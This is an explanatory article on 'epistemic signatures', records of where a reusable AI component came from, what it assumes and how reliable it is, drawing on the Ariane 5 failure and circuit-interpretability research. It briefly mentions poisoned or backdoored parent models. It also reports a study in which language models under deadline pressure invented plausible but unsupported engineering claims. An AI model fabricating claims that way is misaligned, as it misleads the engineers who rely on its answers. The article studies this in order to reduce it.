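# Epistemic signatures for AI components: recording where a reusable module came from, what it assumes and how reliable it is

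## What an epistemic signature records, and why reuse calls for one

An epistemic signature is a record that accompanies a reusable component of an AI system. The issuer, who makes and signs the record, states where the component came from, under what conditions it works and how reliable it is under those conditions, and gives evidence for each statement. A component here is any learned or stored part of an AI system that a developer can move into another system. It may be a small model, a set of added weights, an identifiable piece of a larger network, or a written procedure that an AI agent follows.

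The term "epistemic signature" is not in general use, but engineers and researchers have worked on parts of the idea under other names, including model documentation, software credentials and epistemic metadata. The underlying problem is older than machine learning. A component that works well in one system can fail in another because the new system doesn't meet a condition the component depends on, and nobody wrote that condition down where its new users would look.

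### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 flew for the first time. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES immediately set up an independent inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the loss to software carried over from the previous launcher, Ariane 4.

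The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 had two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Part of the program aligned the measuring platform before launch. On Ariane 4 this alignment function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that after a late hold the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

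While it ran, the function computed a horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the horizontal bias could not get that high in the time available, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after ignition, the conversion failed and the standby unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The main computer processed these data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart.

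The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. Because the computer had a workload ceiling of 80 per cent, they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety. The source code contained no reference to this reasoning, and an outside reviewer was very unlikely to find it in the mass of project documents. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. In 1992 the project replaced the real units with software stand-ins in the whole-system simulations, partly because the units had already qualified on their own.

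Lions and the board noted that the unit's specification lacked a "declaration of limitation", which they thought should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. They recommended that engineers explicitly state all restrictions on use, identify the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents, check those assumptions against the restrictions, and give the documents the same attention as the code.

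A written limit would probably not have saved the flight by itself, because someone would still have had to compare it with a trajectory that the specification left out. The board also faulted the rule that any software exception should stop the processor, which made sense for random hardware faults but not for an error present in both units at once. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering, not just as one unprotected line of code. The accident therefore supports the fairly modest claim that written assumptions give a later user something to check, but help only if someone checks them.

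### Components made by training

Anyone who looked at the right line of the Ariane code could have worked out the limit. Inspecting a part of a modern AI system seldom reveals its limits, because of how developers make these parts.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its *weights* are the numbers used in those operations. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Engineers don't choose individual weights or write comments explaining what each one is for.

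*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal contracts or medical letters. In its basic form it may change every weight, so the developer ends up with a second model as large as the first.

An *adapter* achieves much the same effect with far fewer numbers. The developer keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. In a common design, a layer whose weights form a square table W, with d rows and d columns, computes with W + BA instead, where BA is the product of a tall, thin table B (d rows, r columns) and a short, wide table A (r rows, d columns). If d is 4,096 and r is 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, or one 256th as many. Adapters are therefore small files that are easy to share. But BA works only when added to the particular W for which the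 developer trained it, so the host model is one of the conditions on which an adapter depends.

A *circuit* is a group of connected parts inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what followed it. Researchers look for circuits by switching off parts of the network, or altering their values, and observing how the output changes. Unlike an adapter, a circuit does not come as a separate file, so someone has to decide which parts of the network belong to it.

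All of these components go wrong on some inputs, just as the Ariane conversion could not handle some values. Except in a few very small models, such as networks that only add numbers, nobody can determine those inputs from the weights. The issuer of a record has to find them by testing, and a test covers only what the tester thought to try. Learned components therefore need a statement of limits more than conventional software does, but theirs is harder to write.

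### Origin, assumptions and reliability

An epistemic signature records a component's origin, assumptions and reliability. The origin, or provenance, covers who made the component and from what data, code and earlier components. The assumptions are the inputs, host model and settings for which the issuer established that the component works. The reliability statement gives how often the component does what it should under those conditions and how the issuer determined this.

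Suppose a hospital's developers download an adapter that extracts drug names and doses from discharge letters. Its origin would include the maker, the base model and the letters used in training. Its assumptions might be that the letters are typed, in English and from adult wards, and that the adapter will run on one exact version of one model. Its reliability might be given as an error rate on letters the maker kept out of training.

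Without the assumptions, the hospital cannot tell whether the error rate applies to its children's ward. Ariane 4's inertial units had a good flight record, which was accurate for Ariane 4. Lions saw a "definite risk" in assuming that a unit was valid for Ariane 5 because it had been used on Ariane 4.

Without the reliability statement, the hospital can learn from the assumptions where it should not use the adapter, but not whether the adapter works anywhere else. A bare list of conditions also doesn't show how the issuer arrived at each one. The Ariane partners had agreed on an assumption about horizontal bias at several contractual levels, but they had not tested it against trajectory data.

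Origin is the least useful part of a signature on its own. The inquiry board praised the Ariane 5 programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents", and the engineers knew where the software had come from, but the rocket was still lost. A record still needs to include the origin. If researchers later find systematic errors in the collection of letters, a hospital that does not know what went into its adapter cannot tell whether the adapter is affected. It also cannot be sure that the recorded error rate applies to the version it downloaded.

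Two cryptographic tools deal with that last difficulty. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash, and for functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An issuer can therefore tie the record to the exact adapter file by including the file's hash. A *digital signature* links the file to a person or organisation. The signer holds a private key, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the private key and the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

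A digital signature can verify where a record came from, but not whether its contents are true. In *Authenticity vs. Veracity*, Hardman (2025) distinguishes authenticity, the truth of origin, from veracity, the truth of content, and observes that philosophy and law have long considered it a mistake to confuse them. If the adapter's maker measured the error rate badly or invented it, the signature still verifies and identifies who is answerable for the number. An epistemic signature will normally carry a digital signature, but most of its value lies in statements that cryptography cannot check.

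### Distance between makers and users

When the people who build a component also run it, they can keep much of this information in their heads. Once others use the component, the information has to be written down. Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe a growing distance between the engineers who develop AI components and the scientists and others who use them. They expect the users to accumulate technical debt, meaning hidden problems that someone will have to fix later. According to a figure they cite, outside providers developed and implemented 24 per cent of machine-learning uses in UK financial services. Government bodies and companies had raised the same concern earlier, when they began to buy commercial software off the shelf.

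A model can stay in service for years, during which regulators change the rules, good practice moves on, or someone discredits a data source as biased or inaccurate. An auditor then needs to know what the makers did at the outset. An organisation that cannot identify a model's contributors may also unknowingly adopt a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned.

Barclay and colleagues take their remedy from manufacturing and food supply. A supermarket can trace a product back to its farm and batch, and find other products that contain the same batch. A manufacturer keeps a bill of materials, which lists the parts in a finished item, and some of those parts have lists of their own. The comparison works well for a module's origin but less well for its assumptions and reliability. A bolt of known grade behaves much the same in any machine that keeps it within its rated load, whereas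 an adapter's behaviour depends on the model around it in ways that no one has yet reduced to a rating.

### Another use of the name

A reader who searches for "epistemic signature" may come upon something quite different. Das and Roy (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use the phrase for a vector that measures a language model's uncertainty about one input. Their system, MARTA, has to decide whether a model should answer from what its weights already encode or first look something up in an external store. For an input x it computes

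u(x) = ψ(H, Δ, σ²)

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token (high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates), Δ is the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates, σ² is the variance of the model's internal state, and ψ is a function that combines them. When the uncertainty is low, the system skips the lookup.

The system computes that vector afresh each time it processes an input, and the vector does not include the component's origin or a list of its operating conditions. An epistemic signature in the sense used here describes a component, stays with it from one system to the next, and is based on evidence from outside the component.

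The programming sense of "signature" comes closer. A function's signature lists the types it accepts and returns, and programmers use it to connect one piece of code to another. It doesn't record the function's accuracy or speed, or the evidence for either, and software engineers worked on this gap in the 1990s.

### Credentials for software components

David Parnas argued in 1971 that a software module's interface is essentially the set of assumptions that others can make about it. Formal interface languages captured only a small share of those assumptions. In *Truth vs. knowledge*, Shaw (1996) attacked the doctrine behind these languages, which held that a specification should be sufficient, complete, static and uniform in its notation. She argued that this often fails for practical components because properties other than function may be critical, nobody can name all the relevant properties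 in advance, and full specifications cost too much. Her argument depends on the distinction in her subtitle between what a component does and what we know it does.

Shaw proposed that a component carry *credentials* instead, an open list of properties that people could extend as they learned more. Each entry names a property and gives its value and a degree of confidence in that value. For example, the entry ⟨service, sort, demonstrated⟩ means that the component offers a sorting service and that someone has shown it working in a sample program. The confidence field would also show whether an entry rests on a proof or only on the vendor's word. Shaw built the scheme into UniCon, a language for describing software architecture. Twenty-five years later, *Myths and Mythconceptions* (Shaw, 2021) still listed "software credentials" among its key words.

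Credentials are the older idea closest to an epistemic signature, above all because they accept that the record will stay incomplete. A complete record is hard to produce partly because properties interact. A component may be fast at one security setting and slow at another, so its speed has no single value. With N such properties, a user might ask about up to 2^N combinations, which is more than a thousand for ten properties. Most of these combinations are of no interest, but somebody has to pick out the ones that are. Credentials also have no separate place for the conditions under which a value holds, and for learned components those conditions are most of what a new user needs.

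### Beliefs stored with their assumptions

Early artificial intelligence researchers had approached conditions of this sort differently. A *truth maintenance system* is a program that stores the reasons for each belief. In Jon Doyle's 1979 design, every belief has one or more justifications, each naming other beliefs that must be present and sometimes others that must be absent. When the program retracts a belief, it uses these justifications to find and retract any others that no longer have support. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores with each statement the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. A program can then reason under several incompatible sets at once and rule out any set that leads to a contradiction.

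In the Ariane case, such a system would have stored the statement "horizontal bias fits into 16 bits" together with the assumption "the launcher follows an Ariane 4 trajectory". An engineer who replaced that assumption with Ariane 5's trajectory would have seen that the statement had lost its support before the software failed. The same mechanism also applies to where a claim came from. *A Fundamental Problem*, a set of notes on knowledge representation, points out that a system with several informants has to judge how far to trust each of them, and that this leads directly to belief revision. If a data source is no longer trusted, every claim that depended on it comes up for review.

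Truth maintenance works only on what someone has entered. The engineers would have had to write the trajectory down as an assumption, but people do not notice when they make implicit assumptions. The classical systems also record only whether a statement follows from others. A learned component usually gets gradually worse as its inputs differ more from those it was tested on, so a record has to express how much worse.

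### Epistemic metadata, reliance and trust

*Epistemic Metadata for Computational Engineering Information Systems* (Horsch, Chiacchiera and colleagues, 2023) defines epistemic metadata as annotations that document the knowledge status of data, so that both machines and human readers can act on them. It distinguishes four items for a given body of data: the knowledge claim (what somebody asserts the data show), the provenance, the grounding (the reason offered for accepting the claim), and any validity claims (further claims that support or oppose the knowledge claim).

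Their scheme deliberately stores claims rather than knowledge. Only true things can be known, so a database contradicts itself if it records that one group knows a statement and another group knows its opposite. It can record without contradiction that each group *claims* to know. An epistemic signature needs to store claims for the same reason. An independent tester may well report a lower reliability than the maker did, and a sound record keeps both figures with their sources.

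Horsch and colleagues also think that their field pays too much attention to provenance. In their experience, researchers take more care to state where data come from than what the data mean, and the documentation takes effort that does little for reuse. Barclay and colleagues put more weight on provenance and want every contribution to a model to be visible. The Ariane programme supports Horsch and colleagues' view for projects in which the partners know one another, because its documents were traceable but an assumption was still hard to find. Their argument is weaker for a component that a stranger has uploaded to a public site, because the component's history may be the only protection against poisoned training data.

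*Exploration of core concepts required for mid- and domain-level ontology development* (2024), a later position paper by Horsch, Chiacchiera and colleagues from the same group, considers the person who uses such a record. It starts from the concept of *reliance*. Agent A relies on agent B about a subject when A acts as if A knew that whatever B asserts on that subject is true. This rule only has to hold to a stated level, which may allow for exceptions or a margin of error, so the definition allows for degrees of reliability, which classical truth maintenance did not. A must also have an objective that it will miss if the rule fails.

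A's reliance is grounded in knowledge if A knows that the rule holds. Horsch and colleagues call it *trust* when A relies on B without knowing this. Trust may be blind, or it may be grounded in what they call an explanation, meaning a good reason to trust. They conclude that metadata should document three kinds of grounding: the evidence that makes a claim knowledge, the knowledge that supports an act of reliance, and the explanations that support trust where knowledge is missing. They present the definitions as tentative, and their working group planned to continue until June 2027.

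The hospital's developers can rely on the adapter through knowledge or through trust, and each calls for a different entry in the record. If they run the adapter on a large sample of their own letters and check the results by hand, they are relying on knowledge, up to the error rate they measured, and the record needs their test data. If they accept the maker's figure because a reputable testing institute has signed it, they are relying on trust, with a reason, and the record needs the institute's identity and standing. Both may be sensible. By the same definitions, the Ariane 5 partners trusted that horizontal bias would stay within its limit, since nobody can know something false, but they had planned their tests as though they knew it.

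## Deciding what counts as one component

The hospital's developers need to know which object a figure describes, whether they test the drug-extraction adapter themselves or accept an institute's figure for it. This is fairly easy for an adapter because it comes as a file, whereas a circuit does not. A circuit's boundary depends partly on how researchers searched for it.

### Components with files of their own

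Adapters, separately trained experts and small models are built as separate components. An *expert* is a sub-network that specialises in certain inputs, and a router chooses which expert handles each input. An issuer can identify each of these components by the hash of its file. The hash shows which file a user has, but not what the file will do.

Since an adapter adds BA to a layer's weights W, the layer turns an input vector x into Wx + BAx. The adapter supplies only the correction BAx. The base model supplies Wx, and also x itself, which its earlier layers produced. If the hospital's supplier replaces the base model with a newer version of the same dimensions, the adapter still loads without an error and its hash still matches the record, but W and x have both changed, and nobody has measured the error rate of this combination. The record therefore has to include the hashes of both the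 base model and the adapter. It should also include which layers the adapter attaches to, any constant that multiplies BA, and the numerical precision at which the base model runs, since operators often compress W to save memory.

Files with different hashes can also behave identically. A developer can rewrite an adapter's two tables, B and A, in infinitely many ways without changing what it computes, apart from rounding, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r table M. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash too. A hash mismatch therefore means that the recorded evidence may not apply to this file, but it doesn't show that the file behaves differently.

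An expert's record must name the router, which determines the inputs the expert receives. A small model comes closest to being self-contained, but its behaviour still depends on the tokenizer and the settings for choosing an output.

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* that a large model built out of specialised parts is expensive to train. They and others instead look for reusable parts inside finished models.

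### How researchers extract a circuit

Most language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and an *MLP block*, which processes each position separately. Every head and block reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it, so each can influence any that comes later. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are the heads and blocks, with an edge between two nodes if the later one can read the earlier one's output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges between them. A circuit is a small part of such a graph.

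A common test task gives the model a sentence such as "Mary and Amy met, and Amy handed a pen to" and checks whether it continues with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification. To find the parts responsible they generally use *activation patching*, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers store the output of every component.
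2. In the corrupt run, the model processes an altered prompt that lacks the relevant clue, for instance because an unrelated name has replaced the second "Amy".
3. In the patch run, the researchers swap one component's output for its value from the other run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how far the answer changes.

Researchers test whether a component is necessary by putting a corrupt value into a clean run, and whether it is sufficient by restoring a clean value in a corrupt run. They then keep the components or edges whose effect exceeds a threshold. Testing each component in a separate run is slow, so many methods estimate all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which the answer changes with each component's output.

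The result is still only a candidate. To check it, researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by a stand-in value, usually zero or an average, and compare the output with that of the whole model. If the two agree closely, the circuit is *faithful*. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, write a circuit as a mask m that has a 1 for each part inside and a 0 for each part outside. Each activation z then becomes

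m·z + (1 − m)·z̃

where z̃ is the stand-in value. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus a distance between the two sets of output probabilities, and it reaches 1 when these are identical. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's mistakes along with its correct answers, so faithfulness is not the same as accuracy. Researchers also want a circuit to be minimal, with no idle parts, and complete, with no working part left out. Completeness is the hardest to establish, and Mondorf, Wold and Plank do not guarantee it.

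The score also depends on how strictly the researchers isolate the circuit. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected connections. A faithfulness figure in a record means little unless the issuer states the stand-in value and which connections stayed active.

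### Circuits for simple string operations

If networks contain reusable parts, circuits for related tasks should share some of them. Mondorf and colleagues tested this on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a single transformer of about 58 million parameters on all ten, then searched for one circuit per operation, using 16,000 examples for the search and 4,000 for testing. To find each circuit, they learned a mask with one value per neuron, gradually pushing the values towards 0 or 1 while penalising large circuits. They checked the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, where it recovered every neuron of the true circuits.

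The circuits scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on their own tasks. For most pairs, shared neurons made up 20 to 30 per cent of all the neurons in the two circuits combined. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 36 to 42 per cent. Some of the overlap could be chance, because the circuits are large and the biggest keeps 39 per cent of the model's activations. Two random selections of 30 per cent each would overlap by about 18 per cent. The reversing, swapping and shifting circuits were not interchangeable despite their overlap, and did comparatively badly on one another's tasks.

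An average score can also mislead about what a circuit does. The copying circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on the swap task because swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged, so copying gives the right answer there. It scored only 0.01 on the positions where the two tasks have different correct answers.

The researchers then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeating nor the reversing circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and doubles its last symbol, but together they did so with 78 per cent accuracy. Other combinations lost ability. For example, the reversing circuit's accuracy at reversing strings fell from 96 per cent to 45 per cent when it was joined to the swapping circuit. These results point to some modularity in one small model with a single artificial dataset, but a user couldn't have predicted the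 combined figures from records of the separate circuits.

### A vocabulary of reusable circuits

ModCirc, a method from He and colleagues, aims to build a vocabulary of small circuits that serve many tasks, each with a written description of its function, so that someone studying a new task can look up the known pieces. It finds a circuit for each of several tasks, intersects the circuits in pairs to see what they share, and trains a small neural network to divide the shared portions into modules. A language model then writes each module's description from the text on which the module is most active. These modules resemble the components that an epistemic signature might describe, and the team set five criteria for them.

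They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical language model, using four tasks for the search and four others for evaluation. For one comparison, they used groups of connected components around randomly chosen points in the task circuits.

| Criterion | What it requires | ModCirc | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The module has the same function in different tasks | 0.26–0.40 | 0.26–0.37 |
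| Locality | Its parts lie close together and behave alike | No score in the comparison | No score in the comparison |
| Reusability | It appears in the circuits of many tasks | 0.32–0.37 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Composability | Connected modules combine their functions logically | 0.70–1.00 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Globality | The vocabulary stays small | Cap set in advance | Not applicable |

ModCirc clearly scored higher on reusability, even against random groups drawn only from the shared portions (0.17 to 0.21). The consistency scores are more of a problem for a record, because by the team's definition a module that scores 0.33 keeps the same description on only a third of the tasks. A user who relied on the description elsewhere would often be wrong. The composability scores did not distinguish ModCirc from the random groups, probably because the team could not measure logical fit directly. They instead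 measured how much information one module's output shares with the next module's, which can be high whether or not the two functions belong together.

ModCirc did better on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. After a search on four unrelated tasks, it recovered 23 of the 25 known components for indirect object identification and 7 of 8 for forming acronyms. These figures don't count any unnecessary components it included.

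### The case against clean parts

Many units in a network are *polysemantic*, meaning that each serves several distinct computations. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by overlaying them, so two unrelated tasks may use different features of the same head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reported that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads, and presented this as a sign of a common process. Interventions on some of those heads had the effects expected from the known circuit. However, Li and Subramani (2026) object in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that such overlap can also arise when every task needs the same general machinery, and they apply this objection to the string-editing study too.

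One study extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were built from whole heads and blocks, typically 89 per cent of an example's circuit belonged to a set of parts common to examples of the same task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples. The gap in accuracy rose to 29.4 points, while the common set covered only about 4 per cent of an example's circuit. Addition was an exception, because the heads and blocks that belonged only to its circuit accounted for 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

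The search method also affects which parts are included in a circuit. In the same study, circuits found by two methods for one task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) offers a reason, which is that importance scores vary from input to input. When researchers average these scores over a limited sample and apply a cut-off, small fluctuations determine which parts fall inside the circuit.

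Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits by penalising any edge that an earlier search had chosen. In GPT-2 they found two for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each achieved 100 per cent accuracy with all edges outside it set to zero, and the two shared only 96 edges. The team concludes that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task. The task may still depend on a few core edges. Removing any one of three particular edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. However, when the team split the task by sentence pattern, they found working circuits that avoided all three.

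The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. He applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to one task in GPT-2 small and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it spreads. Of the combinations, 7,561 yielded a statement, and two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed.

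### What defenders of modularity reply

One reply is that circuits that look different may describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but their edges worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two separate rules. Mahale disputes this reading for his own circuits, which agreed on individual examples only slightly more often than chance would predict. Many of his circuits were tiny, and the smallest barely beat guessing. Larger circuits agreed more often, but mainly because they were right more often, and agreement beyond chance stayed close to zero at every size. The two studies are compatible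 if the choice of method matters but the choice of input words doesn't. An issuer who wants to describe "the" circuit for a task would still need to show that the method made no difference.

Another reply is that researchers have looked for parts in the wrong units. Suppose two neurons have activations n₁ and n₂, one function depends on n₁ + n₂ and another on n₁ − n₂. Both neurons serve both functions, but removing only the sum disables the first function and leaves the second intact. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) search for such combinations, which they call subspaces. They borrow the *double dissociation* test from neuroscience, in which removing part A must damage function A and spare function B, and removing part B must do the reverse. In one type of small recurrent network trained on cognitive tasks, selecting neurons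 gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Rotating the coordinates first raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47. For pretrained vision and language models, they mainly tested whether each subspace grouped similar items together, which is weaker evidence than removal.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight table as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors, which is the form of an adapter with r = 1. Only a few pieces should matter on any input, and the output should stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations that an adversarial search chooses to do the most damage. In a language model with 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards,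 they found pieces with recognisable roles, many of which spanned several attention heads, and they edited one behaviour by hand.

Language models also show evidence of a coarser kind of modularity. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same brain network in people relied on overlapping neurons in the models, and tasks that use different networks relied on distinct ones. However, a region for "formal reasoning" is far larger than anything a developer would want to extract and reuse.

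### When a part can carry its own record

The dispute over whether networks have parts remains open, but an issuer can decide about a particular part without settling it. Four conditions are reasonable:

- A stranger can pick out exactly the same object. For an adapter this takes its hash, the base model's hash and the settings for joining them. For a circuit it takes the host model's hash, a full list of the neurons, edges or subspaces inside the boundary, and the stand-in value for everything outside.
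- Removing the part damages the stated function much more than other functions, and more than removing a random set of the same size and type. Li and Subramani used both comparisons.
- The same part does the work across the inputs that the record covers, including those on which a neighbouring function would give a different answer.
- Other defensible search settings lead to the same statement. Mahale proposes that an issuer declare the range of settings and accept a statement only if the share of settings that support it is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated disagreement.

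A component with its own file has to meet only the identification condition, because its maker set the boundary and nobody had to search for it. A circuit has to meet all four conditions. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small fails on agreement between settings, since its most common statement had 41 per cent support and even a lenient α of 0.20 requires 80 per cent. Most of the circuits that Li and Subramani built from heads and blocks fail on removal, and their neuron circuits fail on recurrence. A circuit whose behaviour has been proved mathematically still has to meet these conditions, because the proof covers only the circuit as somebody drew it.

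A pass applies only to the named host model, because the part may take on a different role if a developer inserts it elsewhere. If a part fails, the issuer should attach the record to the smallest unit containing it that passes, often the whole model. The record should list the circuit as a finding about that model, along with the method that produced the finding.

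## Writing the record

Once developers have decided what the component includes, they can fill in the record roughly in the order the facts become available: identity, parent components, data, training procedure, intended use, operating conditions, test results, known failures, issuer, and date and expiry. Each entry should be specific enough to help a reader make a decision without guessing.

### What each field is for

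A component's identity consists of its name, version and hash, plus the base model's hash if the component is an adapter. With these, the hospital's developers can tell whether a published error rate or security warning applies to the file they have. Several files may share a name. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026 by the software security foundation OWASP, gives the example of a single repository for the Qwen3-8B language model that holds four versions, compressed to different degrees. A user who reads only "Qwen3-8B" doesn't know which one the issuer tested.

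The parent components are whatever the developer built on, such as the base model, an earlier adapter or a model that generated training examples. If somebody finds a backdoor in one of them, users who know the exact versions can tell at once whether they need to worry. "Based on Llama" is too vague for this, because Meta has released many models under that name.

In the data field, the developer records where the examples came from, when and how they were selected, and which ones were kept back for testing. The hospital can use this to judge how closely the training letters resemble its own. If the developer writes only "letters from several hospitals", the hospital can't rule out that its own letters were among them. If they were, a trial on those letters would make the adapter look better than it is.

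The training procedure includes the code version, the settings, the random seed and the number of steps. Another team needs these to repeat the training, and the developer needs them to work out why a later version behaves differently. The entry should also give the number of training runs, because if a developer trains twenty adapters and publishes the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck.

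Intended use and operating conditions are easy to confuse. An issuer may intend an adapter for all English discharge letters but have tested it only on typed letters from adult wards. The intended use helps a reader judge how much harm an error could do, since a pharmacist who checks every extracted dose will catch mistakes that an automatic dispenser would act on. The operating conditions are the limits within which the evidence holds. The issuer should state them precisely enough for a person or program to check a new system against them, for example by writing "at most 4,000 tokens" rather than "letters of normal length".

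Test results need to include the number of errors, the number of test items and how the tester chose them. "No errors found" means little without the sample size. An adapter that gets one letter in a thousand wrong has about a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 letters without an error. Separate results for different groups of inputs also help readers whose mix of letters differs from the one tested.

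For each known failure, the issuer should describe the input and what happens, for example that the adapter drops the decimal point when a dose in a letter runs across two lines. A hospital can then block such letters or send them to a person. "None known" could mean that the issuer searched hard or never looked, so the issuer should also list what nobody has tested.

To decide how far to trust the record, the reader needs to know who issued it and whether the issuer also made the component. The record should include the date of the tests as well as its own date. It can expire on a calendar date or after an event, such as a new version of the base model or a change in how the hospital writes its letters. If it has no expiry, a reader could mistake a five-year-old error rate for a current one.

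### Separating verified values from assumptions

A precise entry can still lack evidence. "Error rate: 0.5 per cent" might be a measurement, a target, an assumption carried over from a similar adapter, or a number typed in to complete the form. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) addresses this problem in systems engineering, where teams keep a product's requirements, parts and values together in a machine-readable design model.

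One example is a public design model that reconstructs Apollo 11. It requires five F-1 engines on the rocket's first stage and a lift-off thrust of at least 34.5 meganewtons, but it lists each engine's thrust as 6.77 meganewtons, for a total of only 33.85. Nothing in the model links these numbers, flags the conflict or marks which numbers have been confirmed. To resolve the conflict, an engineer would need a flight evaluation report and committee papers from 1961, neither of which is in the model.

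The team put 15 questions about reasons of this kind to three commercial language models. Under pressure resembling a deadline, nine of 15 answers contained material that the design model could not support, and every invented claim was historically plausible. The team then added metadata about the values and instructed the language models to keep their answers within it. With the metadata, only one of 45 answers was ungrounded, and failures under pressure halved. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the team tested only one engineering example and wrote the metadata by hand.

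Gower and colleagues call a body of engineering claims *epistemically adequate* if a program can find out by query how well grounded each claim is. They set five criteria:

- **Derivation and rationale:** a reader can follow the steps from a requirement to a value, including the alternatives and safety margins that the engineers considered.
- **Epistemic status:** each value carries a label that separates targets, verified values, assumptions and placeholders.
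- **Provenance:** the entry names who produced the value, by what method, at what stage and on what evidence.
- **Completeness and reachability:** the reader can get to every value and document on which the claim depends.
- **Contribution governance:** a claim proposed by an AI system carries a mark of its origin and passes a review before it enters the record.

The Apollo example illustrates the first four criteria. The team presents contribution governance as a hypothesis for later testing.

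Epistemic status is the most useful part of a component record. The hospital can plan around a verified error rate, run its own test where the rate is an assumption, and ignore a placeholder. An older engineering notation called MARTE let engineers mark a value as required, estimated, calculated or measured, but didn't require them to. Gower and colleagues would require a label from a fixed list, so that nobody could invent a flattering one. Anyone who lowered a value's status, say from verified to assumption, would have to give a name, a date and a reason.

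They would also require every number to have a derivation or an explicit "unresolved" marker. An issuer who doesn't know something can still complete the record honestly, and the reader can see what is missing.

### A record for a five-digit adder

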